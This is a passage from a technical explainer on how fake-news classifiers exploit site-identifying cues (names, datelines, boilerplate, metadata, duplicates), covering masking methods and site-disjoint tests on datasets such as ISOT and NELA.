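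They first gave the model every run of two to five characters in the address, and it did no better than always guessing the most common rating. They then tried 12 features, including the address's length, its use of digits and hyphens, and whether the site was on a blog-hosting platform. With these, the model was 53.28% accurate, compared with 50.84% for always guessing the most common rating, a difference of about 26 sites. In their full system, which also used articles, Wikipedia pages and Twitter accounts, removing the address features lowered accuracy from 65.48% to 63.32%.

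Each site was a single example in this experiment, so none of the test sites appeared in the training data. The characters in an unfamiliar site's address evidently reveal little about its reliability. If an address-only classifier did very well on a random split with site-level labels, it most likely recognised the sites. However, Baly and colleagues didn't use article paths, so their result doesn't show how much a path's format reveals.

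*Detection of fake news on CoViD-19 on Web Search Engines* used article addresses together with titles and descriptions. The researchers labelled about 3,350 search results by hand, so an item's label did not simply follow from its site. Adding address features raised the best F1 from 0.71 to 0.81, but the gain varied widely between models. One version of logistic regression improved only from 0.71 to 0.72, and one version of naive Bayes, a simpler method, got worse. Some of the address features describe the site, and the study reports no score with those features removed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from information about the site.

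Hounsel and colleagues also kept the domain name, and their model depended mostly on features of the name and its registration. On their balanced dataset, it separated disinformation sites from the rest with an AUC of 0.95. They then ran it on 1,326,151 websites over five days and checked 100 that it had flagged as disinformation, but only five were disinformation sites. They give three possible reasons: disinformation sites are rare among all websites, the training data may have been out of date, and the model may have learned a quirk of the dataset. Every authentic news site in that dataset was still online, compared with about 34% of the disinformation sites, so the model may partly have learned to detect whether a site had shut down.

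## How page text reveals the site: names, aliases, boilerplate and duplicates

A page usually contains its site's name in more places than its address does. Suppose a scraper saves this text from the invented Daily Beacon's report on the council vote:

```
Home | Local | Politics | Subscribe | Share on Facebook
By Marta Quill, Beacon staff writer
MILLHAVEN (Daily Beacon) - The council voted 7-2 on Tuesday
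to repair the Mill Street bridge. "It can't wait," the mayor
told the Beacon.
Follow us: @DBeaconNews
The Daily Beacon depends on readers like you. Donate today.
© 2026 Millhaven Media Group
```

Only two sentences are about the vote, and both have the site's name attached. When every article takes its site's label, a classifier can predict that label from any one of these traces, as long as the trace appears on most of the site's pages and on few pages elsewhere.

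### Names, datelines and aliases

Sites often mention themselves by name when they quote an interview ("told the Beacon") or refer to earlier coverage. Other sites may cite the Beacon too, but usually much less often, so the name is still a strong clue to which site published the page.

An agency dateline gives the place a story comes from and the news agency that wrote it. One article in Hugging Face's *fake news dataset*, a collection that includes ISOT, has "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" right after its headline. Verma found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones, or about 21,250 real articles and 9 fake ones. A program that labeled articles real if they had the tag and fake if they didn't would have an F1 of about 0.996 on the whole corpus. Verma's logistic regression model, which could use all the words in the headlines and bodies, scored 0.9935 on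 its test set.

In ISOT, the news agency is also the site. Elsewhere, the agency and the site often differ because many newspapers republish agency stories. A dateline then shows who wrote the text but not who published it. The dateline can still help a classifier if reliable sites carry more agency stories than unreliable ones.

Aliases are the other names by which a reader, or a model, could recognise a site. They include:

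- abbreviations, such as NYT for the New York Times
- social media handles, such as @nytimes
- former names, such as Russia Today for RT
- second domain names, such as bbc.co.uk beside bbc.com.

Deleting only the exact words "Daily Beacon" from the example would leave "Beacon" in two places, as well as the handle and the owner's name. If Millhaven Media Group owns several sites with the same rating, its name predicts the label for all of them.

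### Bylines, boilerplate and scraper text

If a reporter writes for only one site, the reporter's name identifies that site as well as the site's own name does. For example, a model trained on a few hundred articles by Marta Quill, who writes only for the Daily Beacon, can use "Quill" to identify the site. Freelancers' names are weaker clues because they appear on several sites. Names can also indicate the type of text. Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, compared four kinds of health writing from 17 sources and found that frequent author and expert names were typical of articles for the general public.

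Copyright lines and donation requests are boilerplate, so their wording hardly changes between a site's articles. A classifier can easily learn to recognize the site from them, even when they don't include its name. For example, "depends on readers like you" would identify a site if no other site in the dataset used the phrase.

Disclaimers are another kind of boilerplate. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) shows a real ISOT article made up of Donald Trump's tweets and the notice "reuters has not edited the statements or confirmed their accuracy". The notice would help a classifier label the article "real", even though Reuters had not checked whether the tweets were true.

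Picture credits have a similar effect for the fake articles in ISOT. According to Verma, "featured image" and "getty images" are among the strongest signs that an article is fake. These phrases reflect how the fake-news sites credited their pictures, and a site could publish accurate articles with the same credits.

A scraper is supposed to leave out menus and share buttons, which are not part of the article, but it estimates where the article begins and ends from the page's layout. Pages on one site usually share a layout, so an error on one page will probably recur on the rest, leaving menu or button text throughout the site's articles.

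Missing text can be a clue too. Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news* excludes ISOT articles of ten words or fewer, which leaves 21,416 real articles and 22,828 fake ones. That is 1 fewer real article and 653 fewer fake ones than in the original dataset. An almost empty body was therefore a nearly perfect sign of a fake article, possibly because many of those pages contained little except a video.

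A transformer with a 512-token limit will receive the menu, byline and dateline of a long article but not the copyright line in the footer. A model that weights individual words can use the footer as easily as the opening.

### Metadata fields

Datasets often store information about each article in separate fields, and some of these fields reveal the label. In ISOT, the subject field is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles, which come from Reuters. For fake ones it is "News", "politics", "left-news", "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". No value occurs in both classes, even for political stories, so the subject field alone determines the label.

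Verma trained a model on the subject field alone, with a vocabulary of nine terms, and it scored an F1 of 1.000. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, a blog post about the same corpus, reports the same score from the subject and date together. Adding the subject to a model that had the full text raised its F1 from 0.998 to 1.000.

Researchers can miss a leak even when they are looking for one. In *FakeSwarm*, Wu and Ye (2023) noticed that ISOT articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real, so they removed the source information. But they also wrote that the subjects didn't help tell the classes apart, when in fact they do. The mistake probably didn't harm their results, because their classifier used only the body text.

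Dates are a weaker leak. Verma counted 2,926 fake ISOT articles dated outside the period the real ones cover, and a model given the date field could identify all of them as fake.

Combining datasets can add new leaks. The Hugging Face collection has a "source" column meant to record which file each item came from. For the real ISOT articles, its value is "kaggle_isot_True", which contains the label.

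### Articles repeated across the split

ISOT contains many duplicates, and a model can get these right from memory when a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets. Verma found 6,251 duplicate body texts, 6,026 of them in the fake class. With a naive random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles, or 19.37%, also appeared word for word in the training set. This is about the share one would expect if some 6,000 texts each appeared twice. About 12,000 of the 44,889 articles, or 27%, would then have a twin. The training set gets 70% of all articles, so about 19% of the test articles would have their twin there.

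The blog post reports only 211 exact duplicates in the same corpus, probably because it compared whole rows, including the subject and date, while Verma compared only the text. An article listed twice under different subjects is a duplicate by Verma's method but not by the blog post's. Only Verma's method is useful here, because a text classifier's input doesn't include the subject or date.

The 19.37% figure is a minimum because Verma counted only identical texts. A copy with a new first sentence would not match, even though nearly all its words would be the same.

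### What each cue contributes to the ISOT score

To measure the leaks separately, Verma used the same kind of logistic regression model throughout and changed one thing at a time in the data:

1. For the metadata, the model was trained on the subject field without any text.
2. For the source tag, a program deleted the opening dateline and every other occurrence of the agency's name. It did this in both classes, so that the deletion would not itself become a clue.
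3. For the duplicates, the program reduced each set of identical texts to a single copy. It did this before splitting the data, since otherwise copies could still end up on both sides.

| Input | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 | |
| Same, without the source tag | 0.9886 | −0.49 |
| Same, without duplicates | 0.9865 | −0.70 |
| Subject field only | 1.0000 | +0.65 |

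Removing both the tag and the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.0121, to 0.9814. That drop is almost exactly the sum of the drops from removing each one separately.

These drops are surprisingly small. The tag alone is enough for an F1 of about 0.996, but a model trained without it loses only 0.49 points. Nearly every article with the tag also has other signs of Reuters, and training without the tag gives those signs more weight. The drop therefore measures how hard the tag is to replace, which can be very different from how much the original model relied on it.

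The same goes for the duplicates. Verma's claim that roughly a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text seems too strong. If the model could classify those articles only from memory, removing the copies should have lowered the score by far more than 0.70 points. The model evidently gets most of them right from other cues.

The figure of 0.70 also reflects more than memorisation. Most of the duplicates were fake, so removing them reduced the fake share of the corpus from 52% to 46%, and F1 depends on class proportions. The removal also left the model with fewer articles to train on. Both changes could account for a little of the drop.

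### One agency or many sites

ISOT is an extreme case because all of its real articles come from one news agency, Reuters. Any feature of Reuters' house style, from its datelines to its disclaimers, therefore indicates the label "real". A model can classify an article as fake whenever these features are missing, without learning anything about the fake-news sites.

A model that had learned this rule would call almost everything from other datasets fake, and one experiment suggests that this is what happens. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained the transformer BERT on several datasets and tested it on others. Two of their training sets were ISOT and NELA-GT-2019, which has articles from 261 sites. Kaggle and FakeNewsNet are collections with labels for individual articles. The scores average the F1 for real articles and the F1 for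 fake ones:

| Training data | Tested on ISOT | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.354 | 0.224 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.961 | 0.671 | 0.600 |

A program that labeled every article fake would score about 0.33 on Kaggle and 0.20 on FakeNewsNet, and the model trained on ISOT did hardly better. Judging from the scores, guessing would have done better on both datasets, though Kishi and colleagues don't break down the model's errors.

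The model trained on many sites did much better on the two unfamiliar collections, but it scored only 0.787 on new articles from NELA-GT-2019, compared with 0.999 for the ISOT model on ISOT. A likely reason is that the model trained on many sites had many more of them to recognise. Its 0.961 on ISOT is harder to interpret, because it may have learned from NELA-GT-2019 that agency-style writing is a sign of a reliable site, which would be enough to do well on ISOT.

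With many sites in each class, no single name separates the classes. Suppose there are 100 reliable sites with equal numbers of articles. Each name then covers about 1% of the reliable class, and a model needs to learn all 100. A word-weight model can do this easily by giving each name its own weight. But removing one site's name would affect only about 1% of the reliable articles, so the score would hardly change even if the model relied entirely on names. To measure the names' effect, a researcher has to remove all of them at once.

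Cues that several sites share also become more useful relative to names. If most of the unreliable sites ask for donations and few of the reliable ones do, the word "donate" appears in more articles than any one site's name, and removing site names would not remove it.

Repeated text also works differently in a dataset with many sites. Copies of an agency story may appear on both reliable and unreliable sites, so the same text can have both labels. Memorizing it then doesn't help the model and could mislead it. Sites also write separate articles about the same events. Zhou and colleagues found more than 100 articles from over 60 sources about the trade accord between the US, Canada and Mexico within two days in 2018. These articles would have shared many names and phrases, though they were not copies.

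### Finding cues in a model's highest-weighted words

A simple way to find such cues is to train a linear model and look at the words to which it gives the largest weights. Since an article's score is a weighted sum, each weight shows which way its word moves the prediction. The blog post lists several weights from its model of ISOT, where negative numbers point to "real" and positive ones to "fake":

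| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| reuters | −17.42 |
| said | −9.89 |
| getty | 10.76 |
| image | 12.38 |

If "reuters" has a value of 0.1 in an article, it moves the total by 1.74 towards "real". "Image" would need a value of about 0.14 to cancel this out. The phrase "washington reuters", which comes from the dateline, also has a large weight towards "real".

After Verma removed the duplicates and the source tag, which was the most obvious cue, the list of the twenty words with the largest weights changed. It now included "said", "video", "image", "featured", "getty" and the names of four weekdays. News agencies usually give the day on which something happened, so "Wednesday" can be a sign of Reuters. A researcher who deleted only "reuters" would have missed this cue.

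Zhou and colleagues recommend such a check for any new dataset, and in their own results it also found shortcuts unrelated to site names. In FakeNewsNet, the top words for unreliable headlines were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". They attribute this to the dataset's fact-checking sources, where most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities. In r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, one of the top words was "psbattle", a tag that a single image-editing community puts at the start of its posts. Because a post's label depends on its community, the tag can give away the label, much as an agency dateline can.

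They also suggest comparing the simple model with a much stronger one. On FakeNewsNet, logistic regression using only the headlines was about 78% accurate, and a transformer using the full articles was 81% accurate. On r/Fakeddit, the simple model was slightly more accurate (86.91% versus 86.44%). If a simple model can use a few odd words to do about as well as a much stronger one, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

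A similar check works for decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no rules. Seidlmayer and colleagues trained 100 trees on their health texts and counted how often each word appeared in the rules. "References" appeared 34 times, "homeopathic" 22 times and "Delhi" 20 times. "Delhi" indicated alternative medicine because many of the studies in that class came from India. The researchers concluded that later versions of the dataset would need to deal with such place names.

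A list of words still needs interpretation. "Image" could come from a picture credit or from a sentence about a politician's image, and a researcher has to read the articles to find out which. A word with a large weight may be so rare that it affects few predictions, while a common cue may have its weight split between several terms, as happens with "reuters" and "washington reuters". On a dataset with hundreds of sites, the names may be too far down the list for anyone to notice, so a researcher should look up each site's name and aliases as well as reading the top of the list.

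Transformers and other neural networks have no single weight for each word, so researchers estimate how much each word contributed to a particular prediction. Siwek and colleagues compared three methods of doing so on ISOT. One, LIME, makes about 1,000 altered copies of an article by deleting or replacing words, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For one of their two networks, removing an average of about five of the highest-ranked words was enough to reverse the prediction, although an article could have up to 750 words. These methods explain one article at a time, so to find out whether a network relies on site names in general, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on many articles and count how often each word ranks highly.

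## How masking works step by step

A masking program replaces a site's names with a neutral placeholder before the classifier receives the article. The replacement is easy to program, but deciding what counts as a name is harder. A careless replacement can also identify the site as clearly as its name did.

### The procedure

These steps cover the whole job, from a raw link to text that a classifier can use:

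1. Map each address to one site. Follow any redirects, take the host name, and look it up in a table that groups all of a site's domain names together.
2. Build an alias list for each site. Include its name with and without "The", abbreviations, social media handles, former names, domain names, the owner's name and the names of regular writers.
3. Delete boilerplate. Count how many of a site's pages contain each line of text, and delete lines that recur on, say, more than a fifth of them. Delete bylines too.
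4. Replace email addresses, links and handles with the placeholders EMAIL, LINK and HANDLE.
5. Replace every alias with the placeholder SITE, starting with the longest.
6. Remove duplicate articles, and only then split the data.
7. Save the rules, and run the same program on training, test and live articles.

The program replaces links before names because replacing a name inside a link can stop it from recognising the rest as a link, which leaves the site's path format in the text. It replaces long aliases before short ones because replacing "Beacon" first would turn "Daily Beacon" into "Daily SITE".

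Searching for duplicates works better on cleaned text. Verma compares articles after removing links, capital letters and punctuation, so copies that differ only in those respects count as identical. This still misses copies with other edits. For *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) built a collection of 87,637 French articles for sorting news into sections such as sport and politics, and removed 132 exact duplicates. He then compared 2,100 articles from four other outlets with the training articles. None matched exactly, but 16 shared more than half of their five-word sequences with a training article.

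Duplicates can also have conflicting labels. If a reliable and an unreliable site both carried the same agency story, keeping one copy means choosing one of the two labels. Dropping both copies avoids that choice.

The last step is easy to neglect once a model is in use. If SITE occurs mostly in reliable articles in the training data, a model may learn to treat it as a sign of reliability. If the team then forgets to mask live articles, none of them will contain SITE, and that model will rate them all too low. Verma likewise calculates word statistics from the training set alone and applies them unchanged to the test set, so that no information about the test articles gets into the features.

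A live article may also come from a site with no alias list. The program can make a short list from the host name, such as "Daily Beacon" from "dailybeacon", but it will probably miss more names than a hand-compiled list.

### An invented article before and after masking

The Daily Beacon, the invented site from earlier sections, publishes a second story about its bridge:

```
By Marta Quill, Beacon staff writer
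MILLHAVEN (Daily Beacon) - Work on the Mill Street bridge will
start in June, the mayor told the Beacon on Friday. The Harbor
Ledger had reported a July start. "June is firm," the mayor said
on the Morning Beam. Send questions to quill@dailybeacon.example
or @DBeaconNews. A map is at www.dailybeacon.example/maps/bridge.
The Daily Beacon depends on readers like you. Donate today.
© 2026 Millhaven Media Group
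```

The host name leads to the Beacon's alias list, which contains "Daily Beacon", "the Beacon", "Beacon", "dailybeacon", "DBeaconNews", "Millhaven Media Group" and "Marta Quill". The program deletes the byline and the last two lines, then makes its replacements:

```
MILLHAVEN (SITE) - Work on the Mill Street bridge will start in
June, the mayor told SITE on Friday. The Harbor Ledger had
reported a July start. "June is firm," the mayor said on the
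Morning Beam. Send questions to EMAIL or HANDLE. A map is at LINK.
```

The Morning Beam is the Beacon's own podcast, but whoever compiled the list didn't know about it, so its name stays in the text. If the podcast is mentioned in 150 of the Beacon's 1,000 articles and nowhere else in the dataset, a model can still identify the site in those 150. The town's name, Millhaven, also stays because it isn't an alias. A model could use it in much the same way if no other site in the dataset covers the town, but deleting it would remove the bridge's location from the article.

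### Finding the aliases that a list misses

Real sites have names that are just as hard to guess. A sample record in Verhoeven and colleagues' misinfo-general dataset comes from the Manchester Evening News, whose host name is `www.manchestereveningnews.co.uk`, but the reporter's email address ends in `men-news.co.uk`. A list made from the host name alone would not include "men-news".

A researcher can find some of these names by counting the articles that contain each word. A word's score for a site is the share of that site's articles that contain it, divided by the sum of the shares at all sites. Suppose "Beam" occurs in 15% of the Beacon's articles and in 0.1% of the articles at each of 30 other sites. Its score for the Beacon is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.03), or 0.83, where 1 would mean that only the Beacon uses it. If "council" occurs in 20% of the Beacon's articles and 10% at each of the other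 sites, its score is 0.06.

In *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises*, Karamshuk, Lokot and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to detect political slant in coverage of the conflict in Ukraine. They labelled each training article with the slant of its news agency, so the classifier could have learned to recognise agencies instead. They used relative word frequencies to find what they call "news source markers". Some of the strongest were names, such as "m24.ru" for the broadcaster Moscow 24, with a relative frequency of 1.00. Others were ordinary words, such as "gospodin", a form of address like "Mr", for the newspaper Kommersant (0.79). Another Kommersant marker was a word meaning "in more detail" (0.69), which probably came from links to further reading.

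"Mr" doesn't belong on an alias list. Deleting every such word would mean removing the newspaper's house style, and the ranking has no obvious point where names end and style begins. "Millhaven" would also score high for the Beacon. Someone who knows the sites therefore has to go through the list and decide which words to mask.

Counting the replacements also helps. Sobhy used a program to replace bylines, section headers and publisher names with a blank token in 199 articles, and the F1 score did not change. But the program replaced only four tokens, so at most four articles changed and the score could hardly have moved. A count that low may mean the text was already clean or the rules missed most of the names. Reading a few dozen of the masked articles would usually show which.

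### Site names that are ordinary words

Some aliases, such as Time and The Sun, are also ordinary words or phrases. A program that ignores capital letters would replace every "time" in Time's articles, which would damage the text and create a new clue to the source. If the program masks only each site's own name, Time would be the only site in the dataset whose articles never contain "time", one of the most common nouns in English. Its articles would also contain far more placeholders than other sites' articles.

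Verma's program converts the text to lower case before it deletes the news agency's name. This is harmless for "Reuters", which has no other meaning. If the dataset had included Time, the program would have removed the capital letter that distinguishes the magazine's name from the ordinary word "time".

Capital letters only partly distinguish outlet names from other uses of the same words. "Time" begins many sentences, some headlines capitalise every main word, and an article about astronomy may write "the Sun" throughout. A stricter program could replace such a name only in certain contexts, such as "told Time", "Time magazine" or a dateline, but it would miss some real mentions. This is probably less harmful than masking ordinary words, as long as the missed mentions are rare, because a model gains little from a name that rarely appears.

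### The misinfo-general pipeline

Verhoeven and colleagues applied much of this procedure to six years of NELA articles. According to the dataset's page, Hugging Face's *misinfo-general*, they started with 7.24 million articles and kept 4.16 million, from 488 publishers. The 43% they discarded includes duplicates as well as articles that failed their quality filters. They also standardised the remaining text and put four kinds of placeholder in it:

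| Placeholder | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| copyright | Parts of sentences hidden to keep the copying within "fair use" |
| twitter | Twitter handles |
| url | Web addresses |
| selfref | References to the publisher that wrote the article |

They removed email addresses too, apparently without a placeholder of their own.

A transformer's vocabulary doesn't include "selfref", so the model would split the word into fragments, perhaps "self" and "ref", which already have meanings from other text. According to the Hugging Face page, users should therefore add the four placeholders to the vocabulary. Each placeholder then gets its own list of numbers in the model, which training adjusts as it does for any other word.

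The dataset still contains a lot of information that identifies the site. The selfref placeholder replaces only the name of the article's own publisher, so the names of other publishers remain in the text. Verhoeven and colleagues also don't list reporters' names or stock phrases among the things they removed. Each record has separate fields for the source, the author, the domain name and the full address. Researchers need some of this information to group articles by site, but a program that joined all the fields into one text would undo the masking. In the Manchester record, for example, the author field contains the newspaper's email address.

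Headlines can also reveal the source. The page's sample from the database that accompanies the articles includes a Daily Record headline that reads "Happy New Year from everyone at the Daily Record and Sunday Mail". The main article files may contain a masked version of this headline, but a user who took headlines from the database would put the newspaper's name back into the model's input.

For articles from 2018, the author, domain and address fields contain only "N/A", so a program can't match those articles to a site by address. It has to use the source name that NELA's compilers recorded.

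### Masking one site's name or every site's

Masking only self-mentions is the more common choice in the work described here. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), which predicts the political leaning of news articles, removed the names of each article's authors and outlet. This mattered because most articles had the same label as their source. The outlet's name often appeared right before the article's text, where a program can easily find it.

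The argument for this choice is that the copied label depends on the publisher, while a mention of another site is part of the content. In the bridge story, the sentence about the Harbor Ledger shows that two newspapers disagreed about the date. If the program also replaced that name with SITE, the Beacon would seem to contradict itself.

But other sites' names can also reveal the publisher, because a site may often cite its sister sites or one commentator's blog. Suppose Reuters and a local newspaper publish the same Reuters story. Self-masking changes the dateline to "(SITE)" in Reuters's copy but leaves it as "(Reuters)" in the newspaper's, so a model can learn that an article containing "Reuters" did not come from Reuters. The two copies also no longer match exactly, so the program should look for duplicates in a version of the text with every site's name masked.

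Masking every name also has a drawback, because the program has to search each article for the aliases of all 488 publishers. An ordinary-word alias such as "Time" could then damage any article in the dataset, not only Time's own. A workable compromise is to replace the publisher's name with SITE and every other outlet's name with a second placeholder, such as OTHERSITE. The model can then detect that an article cites another outlet, but not which one.

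### When the placeholder gives away the label

Replacing a name with a placeholder hides which name it was, but not that a name was there. Suppose 90% of the reliable articles and 10% of the unreliable ones contain SITE. A model that calls an article reliable whenever it finds SITE will be right about 90% of each class. More generally, if the placeholder occurs in a share *a* of one class and a smaller share *b* of the other, and the classes are the same size, its presence alone gives

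$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

In the ISOT corpus, nearly all real articles contain the tag "(Reuters)" and almost none of the fake ones do. Replacing the tag with a placeholder in both classes wouldn't help, because the placeholder would appear in exactly the same articles. A model could use either one to reach about 99.6% accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake articles. Verma avoided the problem by deleting the tag.

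With many sites, a shared placeholder removes some information, because a model can't use it to tell the Beacon from the Ledger. But the model can still learn how often sites mention themselves. Suppose two reliable sites name themselves in 80% and 60% of their articles, and two unreliable ones in 40% and 20%. If all four publish equally often, the placeholder appears in 70% of reliable articles and 30% of unreliable ones, so a model that labels an article reliable whenever it contains the placeholder is right 70% of the time. The placeholder's position can matter too, since "(SITE) -" after a city name is still recognisable as an agency dateline.

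*Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) found a similar problem in a collection of social media posts about COVID-19, in which "@user" replaced usernames and "url" replaced links. The paper looked for two-word phrases that appeared mostly under one label. Real posts contained 93% of the occurrences of "rt @user", which marks a repost, and 87% of those of "@user url". Other phrases typical of real posts included "our daily", "update published" and "states reported", which sound like bulletins from health authorities. The placeholders hid the accounts' names, but the habits of reposting and linking still showed what kind of account was posting.

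Before training the classifier, a team can check whether the masks leak information by counting how many articles in each class, and from each site, contain each placeholder. The team can also train a small model on only these counts. If it does much better than guessing, the masks are leaking.

Deleting site names leaves no placeholders for a model to count, but it can leave gaps in the text. In the bridge story, deletion would produce "MILLHAVEN -" and "the mayor told on Friday". A model can learn to recognise a missing word or the empty brackets left around a deleted name, especially if it is a transformer, which uses word order. Verma deleted the whole opening dateline, including the city, which also removes the brackets. Within a sentence, a placeholder keeps the grammar intact, so deletion is preferable mainly when the placeholder's frequency differs a lot between the classes.

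### NELA's copyright masks

The "@" signs that NELA's compilers added for copyright reasons are also masks. They cover 7 tokens in every 100 in longer articles. In articles of fewer than 200 tokens, Gruppi and colleagues replaced 5 consecutive tokens in every 20, or a quarter of the text.

Neither rule depends on the site or its rating, and practically every article has these masks, so they can't produce the 90-to-10 imbalance described above. But their density shows whether an article is short. If 30% of unreliable articles and 20% of reliable ones had fewer than 200 tokens, calling the short ones unreliable and the rest reliable would be right 55% of the time on balanced classes. Most transformers can detect the length of a short article anyway, so the masks add almost nothing for them. A word-weight model that adjusts for length could infer the length from the "@" signs, unless it discards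 symbols, as Verma's does.

The masks can also reveal roughly when an article was published. NELA's compilers introduced them with the 2019 edition, so in a collection that combines all the years, an article without them is from 2017 or 2018. This would help a model only if the proportion of unreliable articles changed between editions. Verhoeven and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training on each year separately. In their test of performance over time, though, a model trained on 2018 articles would be tested on articles containing the copyright placeholder, which was absent from its training data.

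The masks probably do more harm by splitting names. In a short article, each group of 20 tokens has two places where hidden text meets visible text, so about one in ten two-word names will lose a word. "Daily Record", for example, becomes "Daily @" or "@ Record". In a long article the figure is about one in fifty, assuming that the seven hidden tokens are consecutive. Verhoeven and colleagues worked from text that already had these gaps, so a search for the full name would miss the fragments, though "Daily" alone identifies a site much less clearly than the whole name.

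### Masking all named entities or all nouns

A broader method replaces alias lists with a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the people, places and organisations in a text. A second program then masks everything marked. The recogniser would probably mark "Daily Beacon" as an organisation, and perhaps "Morning Beam" too, even if neither had been listed. It can also use the surrounding words to distinguish Time the magazine from the ordinary word "time", though it sometimes makes mistakes.

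Murayama and colleagues tested this kind of masking for a different purpose. Names go out of date, and a model that learns to associate "Barack Obama" with fake stories from one period may do badly on stories about a later president. They trained BERT on each of four collections and tested it on all four. Some versions replaced each person with an office or occupation from Wikidata, a public database. "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 then both became "President of the United States". The table gives the average accuracy for each method, over four tests on the collection used for training and twelve on the other collections:

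| Masking | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | 0.567 |
| Delete all named entities | 0.768 | 0.606 |
| Replace each entity with its type | 0.774 | 0.591 |
| Replace people with their office or occupation | 0.774 | 0.602 |
| Same, and delete other entities | 0.756 | 0.599 |
| Same, and replace other entities with their types | 0.747 | 0.575 |

Every method lost a little accuracy on familiar data and gained a little on unfamiliar data. A model that relied on names from one period would show this pattern, since those names help only within the same collection. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was still low.

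Deletion's small apparent advantage over type labels on the other collections comes entirely from one of the twelve tests, in which a model trained on celebrity news and tested on the COVID-19 posts scored 0.763 with deletion and 0.568 with type labels. Without that test, the averages are 0.592 for deletion and 0.593 for type labels. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to prefer deletion when a program masks every entity. However, Murayama and colleagues favour deleting the remaining entities after replacing people with their offices, and deletion did better in eight of the twelve tests under that condition.

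These results are only indirect evidence about site leakage. Three of the four collections take their labels from fact-checkers' verdicts on individual items, so the site's name would have been less useful for predicting the label.

Entity masking removes much of what an article is about. The bridge story would begin "LOC (ORG) - Work on LOC will start in June", where LOC stands for a place and ORG for an organisation. A classifier that checks claims against outside evidence couldn't check such a sentence.

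Kato, Yang and Ikeda (2022), in *Domain Bias in Fake News Datasets*, went further and masked nearly every noun. Their program replaced proper nouns with NNP and other nouns with NN, so "Trump's next legislative target: tax reform" became "NNP's next legislative NN: NN NN". They wanted a BERT model to work on subjects it had not been trained on. Their data consisted of 240 real articles on six subjects and 240 false versions of them written by crowd workers. They trained each model on four subjects, used a fifth to choose its settings, and tested it on the sixth.

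Masking lowered the average accuracy from 0.815 to 0.801. Accuracy rose slightly in politics and entertainment, stayed the same in sport, and fell in business, education and technology. The largest drop was in technology, from 0.804 to 0.754.

Kato and colleagues suggest that masking had little bias to remove. Each fake article covers the same subject as a real one, so many of the same nouns occur under both labels and can't predict either. In politics, the two articles in a pair shared 41% of their nouns on average, compared with 34% of all their words. Noun masking might well have a larger effect on site-level datasets, because a site's name occurs mostly under one label in them.

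Nobody could tell whether "NNP's next legislative NN: NN NN" is true, because masking has removed the claim. The model still classified about 80% of such articles correctly, so it must have relied on the remaining words and how the writers put them together. Masking names or nouns leaves both in place.

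## How to test whether a model still relies on the site

Masking can leave traces of the site in an article, and a random split can't show whether a classifier uses them. Researchers can instead hold out whole sites, give sites arbitrary labels, train a model to name the site, or swap one site's name for another's.

Each of these tests misses some cases, as a hypothetical model can show. Suppose a dataset has 400 equally large sites, 20 for each of 20 owners. Each owner's sites share a page template and a rating, and half the owners are reliable. The "template model" identifies the owner from the template but can't distinguish between that owner's sites. On a random split, it gets every label right without using the articles' content.

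### Holding out whole sites

The simplest test is to train a classifier on a site-disjoint split, where no test site appears in the training data, and compare its score with the score on a random split. A model that had only memorised sites would score at about chance on the site-disjoint split.

Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on NELA-GT-2018 with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would be 50% accurate. They describe no masking. RoBERTa is a transformer, and the site-disjoint figures are averages over five splits, with the standard deviation in brackets:

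| Model | Input | Random split | Site-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Headline | 77.45% | 67.18% (4.13) |
| RoBERTa | Headline | 85.22% | 70.40% (4.28) |
| RoBERTa | Headline and body | 96.94% | 80.36% (11.91) |

With the full text, RoBERTa lost more than 16 points on average, but the loss depended heavily on which sites were in the test set. Accuracy was over 90% on the best split and under 60% on the worst. A team that tried only one split could have concluded that the model works well on new sites, or that it is barely better than guessing.

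Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that some test sites resemble the training sites and others don't. To check this, they took the list of numbers that RoBERTa computes for each article just before it chooses a label. They used these lists to measure how far each test site was from every training site, and then calculated a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest training site with the other label}}{\text{distance to the nearest training site with the same label}}$$

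A score above 1 means the nearest site with the same label is closer than the nearest site with the other label. The comparison excluded sites with fewer than 100 articles and covered the ten sites that RoBERTa classified most accurately and the ten it classified least accurately. The best ten averaged 11.59 and the worst ten 5.79. Three other ways of measuring distance gave the same order.

This evidence is partly circular. RoBERTa uses those same numbers to separate reliable articles from unreliable ones, so the articles it classifies correctly tend to lie near training articles with the same label. A measure that didn't come from the classifier, such as the share of words two sites have in common, would be a more independent check.

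Still, the explanation is plausible, and a result from misinfo-general supports it. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on left-leaning and centrist sites and tested on right-leaning ones, MCC fell from 0.56 on familiar sites to 0.19 on new ones, more than three times the drop they found for new sites in general. Zhou and colleagues also warn that new unreliable sites will probably differ from old ones, so accuracy in real use may be closer to the accuracy on their worst splits than to their average.

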